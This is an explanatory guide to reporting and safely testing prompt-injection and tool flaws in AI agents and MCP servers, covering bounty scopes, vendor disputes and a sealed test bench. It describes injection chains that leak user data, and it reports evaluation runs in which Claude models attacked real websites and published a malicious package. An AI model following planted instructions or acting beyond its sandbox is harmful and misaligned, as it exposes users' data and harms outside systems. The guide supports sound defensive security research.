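# Testing, reporting and rating vulnerabilities in AI agents and their tools: bug-bounty scope, proof, severity and limits on testing

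## How agents leak data, and how security flaws are normally reported

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. It can read its user's mail, search files, run code or call a web service, and it chooses which to do next. Much of the text it reads comes from strangers, and some of its tools can send, write or delete data. A stranger who plants an instruction in an email or web page can therefore sometimes make the agent hand over its user's data. Security researchers report such flaws mostly through channels that companies built for ordinary software. These channels don't suit agents well in several ways, because of how an agent's parts connect and who owns them.

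### The parts of an agent and their owners

A language model on its own only produces text. The application around it turns some of that text into actions by passing the model's requests to tools, then adds the results to what the model reads next. Many applications make these connections through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 and later gave to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. According to SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges*, MCP has become the de facto standard for linking agents to business tools. The protocol's maintainers report close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main software kits for building on it, in the release notes of Model Context Protocol (2026).

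*Architecture* (2026), a chapter of the Model Context Protocol specification, describes a host, clients and servers. The host is the application the user sees, such as a desktop assistant or a coding tool. It runs one client per connection, and each client talks to exactly one server. A server is a program that offers tools, either on the user's machine or as a remote service. It usually connects to an outside service that holds the data, such as a mail provider or a code-hosting site.

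The host enforces security policy, handles user consent and authorisation decisions, and controls what passes between servers. A server should receive only the information it needs, never the whole conversation, and should not be able to see into other servers. These limits protect servers from each other but protect the user much less, because the host combines the output of all the servers into one text for the model, and the model can send data it read through one server out through another.

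| Part | Who usually runs it | Its part in a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Model | An AI developer | Follows the planted instruction |
| Host application | The same developer, or a company that builds on its model | Decides which tools the model may call and when the user must approve |
| MCP server | The outside service's owner, an independent developer, or the user | Reads and writes with the user's permissions |
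| Outside service | The company that stores the user's data | Holds the private data, and often the attacker's text as well |
| Directory or registry | Often the host's maker | Helps users find and install servers |
| Deployment | The user or an employer | Chooses the combination of tools and permissions |

One company can fill several of these rows, as GitHub does by publishing the official MCP server for its own code-hosting service. But the rows often belong to companies with no contract between them. Anthropic's directory for its assistant, Claude, lists over 950 MCP servers, many from other firms (*Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*, 2026). Anthropic checks a server against its listing criteria before adding it, but does not security-audit or manage any MCP server. A directory listing is therefore weak evidence about who will take responsibility for a flaw.

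### How the data gets out

Exfiltration is the movement of data to a place where an attacker can read it. With agents it typically starts from an indirect prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in content that the agent reads, which it then follows as if its user had given them. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists what an agent must have for this to end in theft: exposure to untrusted content, access to private data and some way to communicate with the outside. Add the model's obedience, and a leak runs like this:

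1. **Untrusted text enters.** The agent opens an email, a web page, a document or an image that an attacker controls. Tool descriptions count too, since the server's author writes them and the model reads them.
2. **The model follows it.** The attacker's text becomes part of the task.
3. **A tool reads private data.** The user connected this tool for good reasons, and it works with the user's own permissions, so the outside service sees an ordinary request.
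4. **An output channel carries the data out.** Any tool that can make a web request will serve. So will an image that the application loads from an outside address, or a link that the user clicks.

GitHub's MCP server once provided everything needed for a data leak in a single tool. As Willison describes it, an attacker could file an issue (a public bug report) on an open project. An agent that read the issue through the server could also read its user's private code, then expose that code in a pull request (a proposed change to the code). Developers want such a server to read issues, read private code and propose changes.

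The hardest part of this to remove is the model's tendency to follow instructions in the text it reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with queries that keep commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, a candidate can hide a line in their CV that tells the model to approve it. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent such attacks, and describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component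 with privileges that an outsider can get it to use. The attacker can then do as much damage as they could with direct access to the agent's tools.

Vendors have mostly worked on the other steps. Willison lists 17 cases from April 2023 to June 2025, in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Slack and others, and notes that the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the output channel. A host can also require user confirmation, which means the agent must get approval before it acts. Practice differs even within one product. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, manual mode asks the user before the agent edits files or runs most commands. In auto mode, the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal sessions, a second model does that review. MCP servers can also ask for confirmation during a call, for example before a query that would delete data. Two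 people who test the same agent may therefore face quite different barriers, so a report has to state the mode.

### Jailbreaks, injections and ordinary bugs

Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022. Many developers now take it to mean jailbreaking, so some ignore it, since they don't see a model embarrassing its maker as their problem.

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and talks a model into producing content that its developer forbids, such as a recipe for a weapon. An indirect prompt injection harms the user instead. For example, someone asks an agent to summarize a web page, and text on the page makes the agent send their private data to the page's author, who may never have used the AI product. The safety bug bounty that OpenAI (2026) opened in March accepts attacks by third-party text on a victim's agent but excludes jailbreaks. The entry on prompt injection in the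 Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of the root causes of software flaws, also includes a caution that indirect injection and jailbreaking may stem from different weaknesses.

An ordinary code flaw in a tool does not depend on the model. If an MCP server fails to check whether the caller may open a given file, the error is present whichever model the host uses. It behaves the same way on every attempt, and a programmer can correct it in the next version. Swapping the model is therefore a fair rough test, because a code flaw will remain while a prompt injection may work better, worse or not at all. The two can also occur together, when planted text steers an agent into calling a faulty tool. The server's author must then fix the bug, and the host's maker must still explain why a stranger's text could trigger the call.

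### The ordinary routine

Software companies and researchers have an established process for handling flaws, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately, the vendor checks the report and prepares a fix, the parties publish, and whoever runs the product installs the fix. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, defines a vulnerability as a condition or behaviour that allows the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy. Implicit policies matter for agents because few products have a written rule that a web page may not control the user's mailbox. When several vendors share a flaw, or a vendor does not respond, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can step in. CERT/CC avoids the older name, "responsible disclosure", because vendors consider it irresponsible to publish without a patch,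 while finders say the same of slow patching.

A bug bounty programme pays outsiders for reports of flaws, under published rules about which products, flaws and test methods it covers. A vulnerability disclosure programme also takes reports but doesn't have to pay for them. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) studied the policies of 264 AI vendors and found no disclosure channel at 36% of them.

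Reports go to a triager, who checks each one, reproduces the flaw and sets its severity. Triagers are busy, and AI tools have made it easy to find flaws and even easier to write them up. At a forum the CVE Program (2026) held in July, participants complained of duplicates, false positives and hallucinated findings. Several speakers asked for working proof, and one of them also asked that reports include only the text a maintainer needs to reproduce the problem. If a triager's first attempt to reproduce a real agent flaw fails, the report can look much like a false one.

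Many triagers rate severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns answers to fixed questions into a score from 0 to 10. The questions include whether the attacker needs an account, whether the victim must do something, and how much confidential data the attack exposes.

A CVE is a public identifier for one vulnerability. It gives security teams and scanners a common way to refer to the flaw, but it doesn't indicate how urgent the flaw is. More than 530 organisations can issue CVEs, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* limit each organisation to a defined scope, which for a supplier is often its own products.

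### Where agent flaws strain the routine

Prompt injections can be hard to reproduce because models do not respond identically every time, so the same planted text may work on one attempt and fail on the next. If the attempts are independent, an attack that succeeds one time in five will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, and a triager who stops there will close a valid report. Programmes have begun to write rules for this. OpenAI, for example, asks that an injection work at least half the time.

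A developer can also change the model behind a hosted product without changing the product's name. If an attack that worked on Monday fails on Thursday, the reporter often cannot tell whether the vendor fixed the flaw, the model changed for another reason, or the result was due to chance. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and drew on consultations with 49 experts. Developers said they need to know the model, its version, the route of access and the location, since Claude, for example, is available through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products. Most of the reporting forms have a proper field only for the model's name. The July 2026 release of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives some help because every request carries the protocol version and the client's identity, but those fields describe the application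 and do not name the model inside it.

Reporting is also harder when a flaw has several possible owners. In June 2026 the firm Tenet Security disclosed an attack that hijacked coding agents through services connected over MCP, such as the error-tracking service Sentry. Forkast reports an 85% success rate across several products, including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor. At least four companies could therefore be responsible for the flaw, and each might reasonably expect another to fix it. Longpre and colleagues found that companies don't pass such reports on by default, so the finder has to write to each one, using a different form each time. Their reporting tool can send one report to many recipients, including CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*, CERT/CC's experts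 will review the reports and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and integrators.

The most awkward difference is that there may be nothing to patch. Coordinated disclosure assumes that a fix will end the problem, but if David C is right, no fix will completely stop a model from following instructions in the text it reads. Some in the industry conclude that this behaviour is not a vulnerability. NVIDIA argues that the statistical behaviour of models, including their susceptibility to adversarial input, falls outside CVE's definition of a vulnerability, and that application designers must deal with it. The study of 264 vendors seems to take the opposite view, that a command which leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whether it exploits a database or a language model.

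The two positions differ less than they seem to when an agent leaks data. NVIDIA argues that the flaw lies in the application rather than the model, and someone can still fix the application. According to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025), a working group drafting guidance on when AI flaws should get a CVE also held that most issues arise in the applications of models, not in the models. If an application lets one untrusted page reach both a mailbox and an open web request, its maker can correct the defect by removing the channel or adding an approval step. A report is therefore stronger if it identifies the missing control than if it shows only that the model can be tricked.

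This works less well when users combine tools themselves, such as a mail server from one company and a web tool from another, because each company can truthfully say that its own part works as designed. Willison thinks vendors can do nothing to protect these users. That may be too strong, since the host still decides when to ask for approval.

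## Finding out who accepts the report

A researcher who watches an agent leak data will usually write to the company whose name is on the product. Often that's the right company. But several companies may have played a part in the leak, and a company that receives a report about somebody else's part will probably close it. Four questions, asked in this order, usually lead to the right recipient:

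1. Which component failed?
2. Who maintains that component?
3. Does the maintainer take security reports, and does it pay for them?
4. Does it accept this kind of flaw?

The same leak can belong to different companies depending on what went wrong, so it helps to work that out before looking at which programmes pay. Suppose an agent reads a planted instruction in a support ticket, opens a private file through a file server and posts the contents to an outside address. If the server returned a file from outside the folder the user had shared, the server's author has a bug to fix. If the server returned only what the user had allowed, the host is the better place to report it, because it let the agent send data to a new address without the user's approval. A quick check is to identify the smallest change that would have stopped the leak and who could ship it.

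When two companies could each have stopped an attack, a separate report to each will work better than a single report. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) asks researchers to write separately to each organisation that a flaw affects. Anthropic's bounty rules also ask for one vulnerability per report, unless the researcher has to chain several to show the effect.

### Software kits, sample servers and other people's servers

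In the MCP ecosystem the right recipient depends on where the faulty code sits, and for some code there is no recipient at all.

Many developers build Model Context Protocol servers with one of the official software development kits (SDKs), libraries that handle the protocol in a given programming language. Under the protocol's *Security Policy*, researchers report a flaw in an SDK to its maintainers through GitHub Security Advisories, a private reporting channel. The maintainers then check whether the SDKs for other languages have the same flaw, so that all the fixes can be released together, and GitHub assigns the CVE. Qualifying flaws include authentication bypasses, leaked access tokens and access to another customer's data. If the flaw is in the specification, the SDK's maintainers raise it with the specification's maintainers. A researcher who can't tell which repository is at fault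 can ask the project's Security Interest Group, which the project describes as the first stop for such questions.

The project also publishes reference servers, which are sample programs for developers to learn from. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) notice attached to them, that repository does not accept vulnerability reports because the samples are not production-ready. If a developer copies a sample's bug into a real product, the report has to go to that developer. Another version of the notice, written in Anthropic's name, excludes the samples from bounties and limits bounties to the kits that Anthropic itself maintains. Since Anthropic has given MCP to a foundation, anyone hoping for payment should first ask which kits, if any, still qualify.

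Everything else is an outside server, and its own maintainer is responsible for it. Reporting to that maintainer can work well. Matthews (2026) reported in November, in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, that the firm Alt Security had found dozens of flaws in software built on MCP. A flaw in an Amazon Web Services (AWS) server let the researchers get past authentication checks in a test cloud account. AWS confirmed it in a public bulletin, told users to upgrade and thanked the finder by name. Alt Security said that the five flaws it had made public had fixes available, but that many of the dozens it had reported privately were still awaiting fixes. Its co-founder Noa Hen mainly blamed the way developers had implemented MCP rather than the protocol itself, which is a reason to report flaws to those developers instead of the protocol's maintainers.

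Host makers differ in which reports they accept about the servers their products connect to. Anthropic's 2025 policy excludes any system that a third party owns or runs, even one under an Anthropic domain, so it probably excludes most of the servers in Claude's directory. The newer bounty policy, which Anthropic published on 7 May 2026, doesn't mention MCP servers. It distinguishes core from non-core assets, and the programme's page on the bounty platform HackerOne has the current list of assets, which a researcher should check on the day of filing. Under the newer policy, Anthropic may pay the finder $100 if it coordinates a fix that a third party makes.

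OpenAI's safety bounty goes further and accepts flaws in connectors and MCP integrations that an attacker could use to cause material harm, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* gives unauthorised data access and actions under someone else's account as examples. The bounty most likely covers how OpenAI's products use an MCP server. Researchers still need to report a coding error in another firm's server to that firm, since OpenAI can't fix it.

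If a maintainer has no security contact, the reporter can send the report to CERT/CC. The host's maker may also want to know about the vulnerability if its directory lists the server.

### What the programmes accept

None of the large AI companies' main bounties pays for a plain jailbreak. The companies describe the agent flaws they do accept quite differently, so a report of the same leak may need a different opening paragraph for each one.

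Google's rules are the easiest to misread. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* says that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are all out of scope, which would seem to exclude almost every leak described so far. But Briefly's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* reports that Google accepts an injection that summarises a victim's email and sends the summary to the attacker. The two accounts are consistent if Google is excluding injections that only change what the model writes. A report to Google should therefore lead with the stolen email and then mention the injection as the way it was stolen.

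Microsoft's rule is nearly the same, though worded differently. It excludes injections whose results only the attacker sees, and chat answers that are only wrong or offensive. Mozilla's 0DIN instead buys flaws in other companies' products. The test in its *Program Scope* is whether an attacker can read, write or execute something through the application without authorisation, and 0DIN prices the three separately.

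| Programme and date of rules | Agent flaws it accepts | Main exclusions | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety (March 2026) | Third-party text that makes a victim's agent leak data or do harm; flaws in connectors and MCP integrations | Jailbreaks; content-policy bypasses with no demonstrable harm | Up to $7,500 |
| OpenAI Security (March 2026) | Access to data or functions beyond the user's permissions | Abuse and safety issues that are not security flaws (these go to the safety programme) | Up to $100,000 |
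| Anthropic (May 2026) | Flaws in infrastructure and code, with a working proof of concept | Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations, dependency hijacking | $100 for a documentation change or a third party's fix; the policy text sets no other amounts |
| Google AI (October 2025) | Attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak sensitive data without approval, or persistently manipulate the victim's AI environment | Jailbreaks, alignment issues, injections that affect only content | Up to $20,000 for changes to an account or data; up to $15,000 for data theft; bonuses can raise the maximum to $30,000 |
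| Microsoft AI (November 2024) | Critical or important flaws in Copilot and Bing's generative search | Injections that affect only the attacker; third-party software; user configuration; flaws that a documentation update resolves | $4,000 to $30,000 |
| 0DIN (April 2026) | Unauthorised reading, writing or execution through listed agents | Flaws that affect only the model's output (0DIN handles these in a separate category) | $1,000 to $15,000 |

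The maximum rewards in OpenAI's safety and security programmes are far apart, but the company may move a report from one programme to the other, depending on scope and on which team owns the problem. The maximums are also a poor guide to typical payments. Quinn found that the first two rewards in the safety programme averaged $500, while rewards in the security programme had averaged about $591 over three months. A researcher whose injection also gets past an access control still has good reason to start with the security programme, because OpenAI asks researchers to report access beyond a user's permissions there.

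Anthropic's policy covers "vulnerabilities in our infrastructure and code" and excludes "issues related to model content and responses". It doesn't mention prompt injection, and an agent that obeys a stranger's email could arguably fall on either side. A report of this behavior has a better chance of being accepted if it identifies the code that should have stopped the action, such as an approval step that did not appear. For Claude Code, even such a report may be rejected. Anthropic is reworking the prompt that asks users to approve commands, and warns that it will probably close reports of ways around the prompt as duplicates if the new design will fix them. Microsoft similarly excludes types of flaw for which it is already investigating broad mitigations.

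Anthropic treats a product in research preview or beta as non-core for the first month after release, and presumably pays less for flaws in it. Many agent features first appear as previews. For most flaws found in that month, waiting to report them for a possibly higher payment isn't worth it, because Anthropic pays only the first person to report a flaw and users stay exposed in the meantime.

Anthropic runs a separate bounty for model safety. Researchers have to apply to join and must sign a non-disclosure agreement to take part, so anyone who wants to publish should read the terms before applying. Researchers can report jailbreaks outside that programme to an email address the company provides.

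Google's rewards depend on the product as well as the effect of the flaw. Reports of flaws that allow data theft can earn up to $15,000 for its flagship products (Search, the Gemini apps and the main Workspace applications) and for a second tier that includes AI Studio and the coding agent Jules, but only up to $10,000 for other AI integrations. Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* explains the $30,000 figure as the $20,000 top reward plus bonuses for exceptional reports. Flaws in Chrome's AI features may fit better in the browser's own programme, which now has reward categories for them, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*.

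Microsoft's entry is the oldest in the table, and its exclusion of third-party software may be partly out of date. Quinn reports that Microsoft and Google have extended their programmes to third-party open-source code that affects their cloud services. Microsoft also directs reports of flaws in related online services to its separate Microsoft 365 bounty, and offers to reroute reports submitted to the wrong programme.

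0DIN is most useful when a product's maker has declined a report or doesn't pay for that kind of flaw. Its list includes Google's Antigravity, Microsoft's Copilot, OpenAI's Atlas browser, Perplexity's Comet browser and the coding tools Cursor, Windsurf and Kiro. 0DIN marks prompt injection as not applicable for Gemini in Google Workspace, and it lists no Anthropic products. It pays $1,000 to $5,000 for flaws that allow data theft, and $5,000 to $15,000 for flaws that let an attacker run code or commands. A buyer like 0DIN cannot promise that another company won't take legal action, so the product's own rules still matter to testers.

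### When the vendor calls the behaviour intended

A company can reply that its product works as designed even when a report has reached the right company and describes a kind of flaw it accepts. Three disputes from the past year or so show the reasoning behind that reply.

When users first open a project folder, Claude Code asks whether they trust the folder. A file in the project can list MCP servers, and when a session opens, Claude Code starts the local ones as programs on the user's computer. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (2026) pointed out that a stranger can propose a change to that file. If the project's maintainer switches to the stranger's version to review it and opens Claude Code, the stranger's program runs before the maintainer has typed anything, even if nobody has signed in.

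Anthropic replied that the behaviour was "working as designed". In its view, a user who trusts a folder also trusts whatever they later bring into it, including other branches, and the code editor VS Code treats trust the same way. The trust prompt is therefore not meant to prevent malicious changes to a project the user already trusts.

Immersive Labs accepts that this describes Anthropic's rules correctly, but it disagrees with the rules. It argues that trusting a project is different from trusting every change anyone proposes to it. It also thinks the comparison with an editor is weak, because opening an agent can execute the project's content. It proposes recording a fingerprint of each configuration file when the user grants trust, and asking again if a file changes. It admits that some users would click through the new prompt.

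This is a convincing argument about design, but it was likely to be rejected as a vulnerability report because the attack needs a permission that, by Anthropic's definition, already covers it.

Google's refusal over Antigravity, its coding tool, was different because Google keeps a public list of the product's known issues and doesn't reward reports about them. In the list, Google acknowledges that text from untrusted sources can make the agent leak files, or run commands if the user has allowed it to run them automatically. So a plain leak through Antigravity's main agent was ineligible, even though Google's AI programme generally pays for reports of data theft. The list doesn't cover the product's browser agent. The general reward table doesn't show this exclusion.

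The security firm Mindgard reported a flaw in Antigravity the day after its release in November 2025. According to Mindgard's *Forced Descent* (2025), instructions in a malicious project could make the agent overwrite a settings file outside that project. A program chosen by the attacker would then run every time Antigravity started, even if the user had uninstalled and reinstalled Antigravity. Google closed the report two days later as intended behaviour and pointed to the list.

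Mindgard replied that this wasn't a prompt injection, since Antigravity follows a project's rules file by design. That seems weak, because the rules came from a stranger and the user never saw them. Mindgard's much better argument was that the attack worked with automatic command execution switched off, and Google, in its list, asks researchers to report attacks that do. The attack also worked with access to files outside the project switched off. Google reopened the report.

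Mindgard then noticed that Google had widened the list while the report was open. The entry on data leaks had mentioned one route, the preview of formatted text, and now covered "multiple vectors". Mindgard argued that even the new wording didn't cover the flaw it had reported. Still, researchers should save a dated copy of every rule they rely on. Anthropic promises that flaws disclosed before a policy change stay under the old policy, but without a copy it may be hard to show what the old policy was.

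The third dispute concerned MCP itself. When a server runs on the user's own machine, the host starts it with a command from a configuration and communicates with it over a type of connection called stdio. In April 2026, OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* called this a critical flaw in the protocol, because an outsider can run commands on the machine if an application lets them influence the configuration. OX counted over 7,000 publicly reachable servers and put the possible total at 200,000.

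Anthropic called the behaviour "expected" and declined to change it. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a critical blog post whose author distributes a rival security product, quotes Anthropic's view that the design is "a secure default". The makers of FastMCP, a toolkit for building servers, also told OX that they did not consider it a vulnerability. LangChain, which makes a framework for building agents, said that the application's author must check untrusted input. The MCP project's security policy explains that the kits do not try to defend the host against a malicious local server because such a server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run", and that the connection "is not a sandbox".

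That reasoning seems right where only the user can write the configuration, because someone who can already choose which programs run on a machine gains nothing from this behaviour. It fails when an application fills in the command from a web form, or from text that an attacker has steered a model into writing, but in those cases the flaw is in the application. OX's own results fit this reading, since its table of CVEs lists ten products and has no entry for the protocol. Three of those products had a patch at the time of publication. Whether the attack needs any action by the user also depends on the application. OX found that Windsurf was the only coding tool where it needed none, while the makers of Cursor defended their product on the ground that a user must click to accept the change.

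OX's best counterargument comes from Flowise, a tool for building AI applications. Its developers filtered commands, as Anthropic recommends, but OX got past the filter in one step. If careful developers can fail at this, a safer default in the kits would protect many more people than a warning does. OX proposed several such defaults, including a list of allowed commands and a switch that developers would have to turn on before using the riskier settings. According to the blog post, Anthropic declined them all and added a caution to its documentation. OX has the stronger argument about what the kits should do, but a researcher with a working attack on one application should still report it to that application's maintainers, who can fix it now.

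In all three disputes, the vendor argues that the user accepted the risk at a stated boundary, such as a trust prompt or a configuration file. Vendors need such a boundary because a coding agent exists to run code, and without a fixed point at which the user takes responsibility, every use would count as a flaw.

The researchers reply that users don't understand what they are accepting. That is plausible, but neither Immersive Labs nor Mindgard tested it on users. Their evidence from the products is stronger. Antigravity's chat never loads if the user declines to trust the folder, so anyone who wants to use the product has to accept. Its prompt also warned that an agent might leak or lose data, but not that a stranger's program might keep running after the user had closed the project. A triager would find it much harder to dismiss a specific gap like that than a general claim about users.

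### Checking for a broken promise

A researcher can find out before filing whether a "by design" answer is likely. The question is whether an attacker obtains something that the vendor has stated, in writing, they should not be able to obtain. It takes four steps:

1. Find the statement. It may be in the documentation, in the description of a setting, in the text of an approval prompt, or in a list of exclusions that makes an exception.
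2. Put the product into the state where the statement applies. This is usually the strictest setting, and a default setting is the next best.
3. Write down everything the victim has to click, install or configure, and compare it with what the vendor treats as consent. If the consent already covers the effect, expect a refusal.
4. Show the effect, and say what the attacker could already do without the flaw.

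The researcher ndevtk's report on Antigravity follows this pattern closely. ndevtk first switches on the product's secure mode, in which the agent should not run code without asking, then shows that planted text can cause code to run after a restart. The report cites the line in Google's known-issues list where Google invites reports when automatic execution is off. It also mentions that VS Code's agent asks before editing the same kind of file. That comparison is useful background, but Google never promised to match VS Code, so the report is right to rely mainly on Google's own words.

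The same behaviour can pass or fail this test depending on the mode. When Claude Code is set to accept edits automatically, Anthropic lets the agent change files in the working folder without asking, but promises that it will ask before touching anything outside. The bounty policy makes the user responsible for edits inside the folder, even if other software later runs the edited files, so a report about such an edit will fail. A report can cite Anthropic's promise if a stranger's text made the agent write outside the folder without asking. In manual mode, the promise covers more actions.

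The test gives mixed results for the three disputes. Immersive Labs had no statement to cite, because Anthropic's definition of trust covered later changes. Mindgard had two, one in Google's list and one in the setting for files outside the project. OX had none to cite against the MCP kits, but if an application's developer says it filters commands, a way past the filter does break a promise.

A researcher still has options if the flaw breaks no promise. Anthropic may pay $100 for a report that leads it to document a risk, while Microsoft typically pays nothing for such reports. Another component may come with a promise that the first one lacks. 0DIN may buy the flaw if the product is on its list. The researcher can also publish the finding as a criticism of the design after telling the vendor. OX did this and says Anthropic did not object.

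## Building a test that touches no one else's system

A researcher usually has to cause a leak to show that a product does not protect data as its maker promised. An agent chooses some of its own steps, so a careless test can send real data to the wrong place or leave an instruction where a stranger's agent will read it.

Bounty rules leave little room for such accidents. Anthropic requires testers to exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove it exists, to keep no data they come across, and never to attack anyone else's account. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records, forbids even attempting to access someone else's data. Both companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action over research, but only to people who follow the rules.

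The simplest way to comply is for the tester to own everything in the test: both accounts, the data, the services the agent connects to and the server that receives the leak. The usual exception is the model, which runs on its developer's computers and which the tester uses as an ordinary customer.

### A mail assistant on a test bench

Suppose a company sells a mail assistant. It reads its user's inbox, opens files through a document connector (an MCP server linked to a document store) and can fetch web pages. The maker's documentation promises that the assistant will ask before it sends anything outside the user's organisation. A researcher suspects that a stranger's message can make it send out a document without asking. This invented case needs seven steps:

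1. Create two accounts, one for the attacker and one for the victim. Here they are two mailboxes on a small mail server that the tester runs. The assistant works for the victim, and the attacker's account can't open the victim's documents. This shows that an outsider could carry out the attack. With only one account, a triager can object that the tester attacked nobody but themselves.
2. Plant canary data, which is invented information with a unique mark. The victim's store holds ten made-up files. One is a price list with a random reference number and an imaginary supplier. If that number turns up outside the store, it came from that file. Without a canary, the tester has to leak something real, or else show text that the model might have made up.
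3. Replace each outside service with a stand-in, a small program that answers the assistant's requests with prepared data. A tenant (a customer's own separate area of a shared online service) can also serve if the tester controls it. In the example, a stand-in replaces the document store. This shows that the leak doesn't depend on a fault in one company's store. Without it, the test runs on someone else's computers, and a mistake there can affect other customers.
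4. Send the leak to a server the tester owns. The server records each request and returns an empty page. A request that contains the reference number proves that the data reached a place where an attacker could read it. The assistant's own statement that it has sent a file doesn't prove this. Free public sites that capture web requests are a poor substitute, because the people who run them can read whatever arrives.
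5. Block all other outbound traffic. The assistant runs in a virtual machine, and a firewall lets it reach only the model, the mail server, the stand-in and the receiving server. The firewall's log then shows that the test stayed inside the bench. Without the block, a wrong guess by the model can become a request to a real company.
6. Log every tool call, with its inputs, its result and any approval the assistant asked for. The log shows how the document got from the store to the server. Without it, nobody can tell whether the assistant made the request or a mail filter did while checking links.
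7. Run a control, which is the same test without the planted instruction. If the document stays put, the instruction caused the leak. Without a control, the assistant may have sent the file because the user's request was vague.

In the example, the victim asks for a summary of the morning's mail. The tool log shows the assistant reading the stranger's planted message, opening the price list and then fetching an address on the tester's server. The server recorded a request containing the reference number at the same moment. A screen recording shows no approval prompt. In the control run, the assistant summarises the inbox and never opens the store. A report will need more than one pair of runs, but this pair already connects the planted message to the missing approval prompt.

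### Canaries and controls that mislead

The most common mistake with a canary is placing it where the model can read it without opening the document. If the reference number also appears in the planted message or the user's request, the assistant could copy it from there. The tester should put the number only in the document and change it for every run, so that an old log entry can't be mistaken for a new one.

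Models also paraphrase, so an assistant that summarises the price list before sending it may drop a random number but keep the supplier's name and a price. If the list contains a few distinctive invented facts, the tester can recognise a partial leak.

The form of a canary can also change the result. In August 2025 GitHub announced that its MCP server would scan the contents of tool calls for secrets such as access tokens when a call involves a public repository. A canary that looks like a token might therefore fail to get out, while an invented salary might get through. The tester should use the form that matches the claim, or try both if the claim is about private data in general.

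A control should differ from the attack in only one respect. In the mail example, the control message keeps the sender, subject, approximate length and link to the tester's server, and omits only the instruction. If the assistant visits every link it sees, the server will record a request in both runs, but only the request from the attack run will include the reference number. A control with no link would hide that difference.

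A stand-in for a tool should keep the real tool's name and description, because the model reads both and different wording makes a slightly different agent. If the real connector's code is public, it's better to run that code and replace only the service behind it.

### When the network block isn't real

Testers can easily mistake an open test environment for a sealed one. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company and its evaluation partner, Irregular, made this mistake. The tests asked Claude models to break into fictional targets and told them they had no internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, across six runs, in which a model got into the real systems of outside organisations.

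In one incident, the fictional target had the same name as an active website. When Claude couldn't reach the simulated company, it attacked the real one and obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.

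Anthropic had set those models to attack, with some of its usual safeguards off, so a mail assistant on a test bench is much less likely to do as much damage. But the same mistakes are possible on any bench. A sentence in the prompt doesn't block connections, so before planting the instruction, the tester should try to reach an outside address from every machine and through every tool, and confirm that each attempt fails. Anthropic thinks checking every internet path in advance and watching the logs during the runs would have helped it find the problem sooner.

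Invented names also need checking. Addresses ending in .test or .example are safe for imaginary suppliers and colleagues because internet standards prevent anyone from registering them. A public package registry is never part of a private test setup, even if the tester uploads only a harmless package, because other people's systems install packages from it automatically.

If the agent runs on its vendor's computers, the tester can't put a firewall around it, but some vendors provide a partial substitute. In Anthropic's cloud sessions for Claude Code, for example, users can switch off network access or allow only specific domains. Without such controls, the tester should use a new account with no real data, disconnect every tool the test doesn't need, and read the logs from each run before starting the next.

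### When a stand-in is enough

A stand-in is enough when the outside service only stores and returns data in the attack. This is true of the mail assistant, where the claim is that the assistant sends a document out without asking. A tester can show this with any store that returns the document on request.

A local imitation isn't enough when the claim depends on the outside service's own defences. An imitation of GitHub's server won't include GitHub's secret scanning, for instance, so a token that leaks from the imitation may not leak from GitHub. A claim that the scanner misses something can be tested only on the real scanner.

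A home-made harness can give misleading results if it leaves out parts of the agent's own application. When Claude Code fetches a web page, a separate model usually reads the page first, and Claude receives that model's answer instead of the raw text. A harness that feeds the raw page straight to Claude would probably make an attack look easier than it is. A harness that calls the model directly also has no approval prompts, so a tester who claims that a prompt failed to appear has to run the released product in a stated mode and record the screen.

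Researchers can sometimes test a real service without involving live customers. Salesforce asks them to use test accounts and, whenever one is available, a Trial or Developer Edition. According to Salesforce's training material, researchers invited to its bounty also get a controlled environment that mirrors production. When available, such an environment is better than either alternative because it has the real filters and nobody else's data.

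It usually makes sense to develop the attack on a stand-in and repeat it on the real service only once it works there. Most of the failed and half-understood attempts then happen on the tester's own machine.

### Getting the owner's consent

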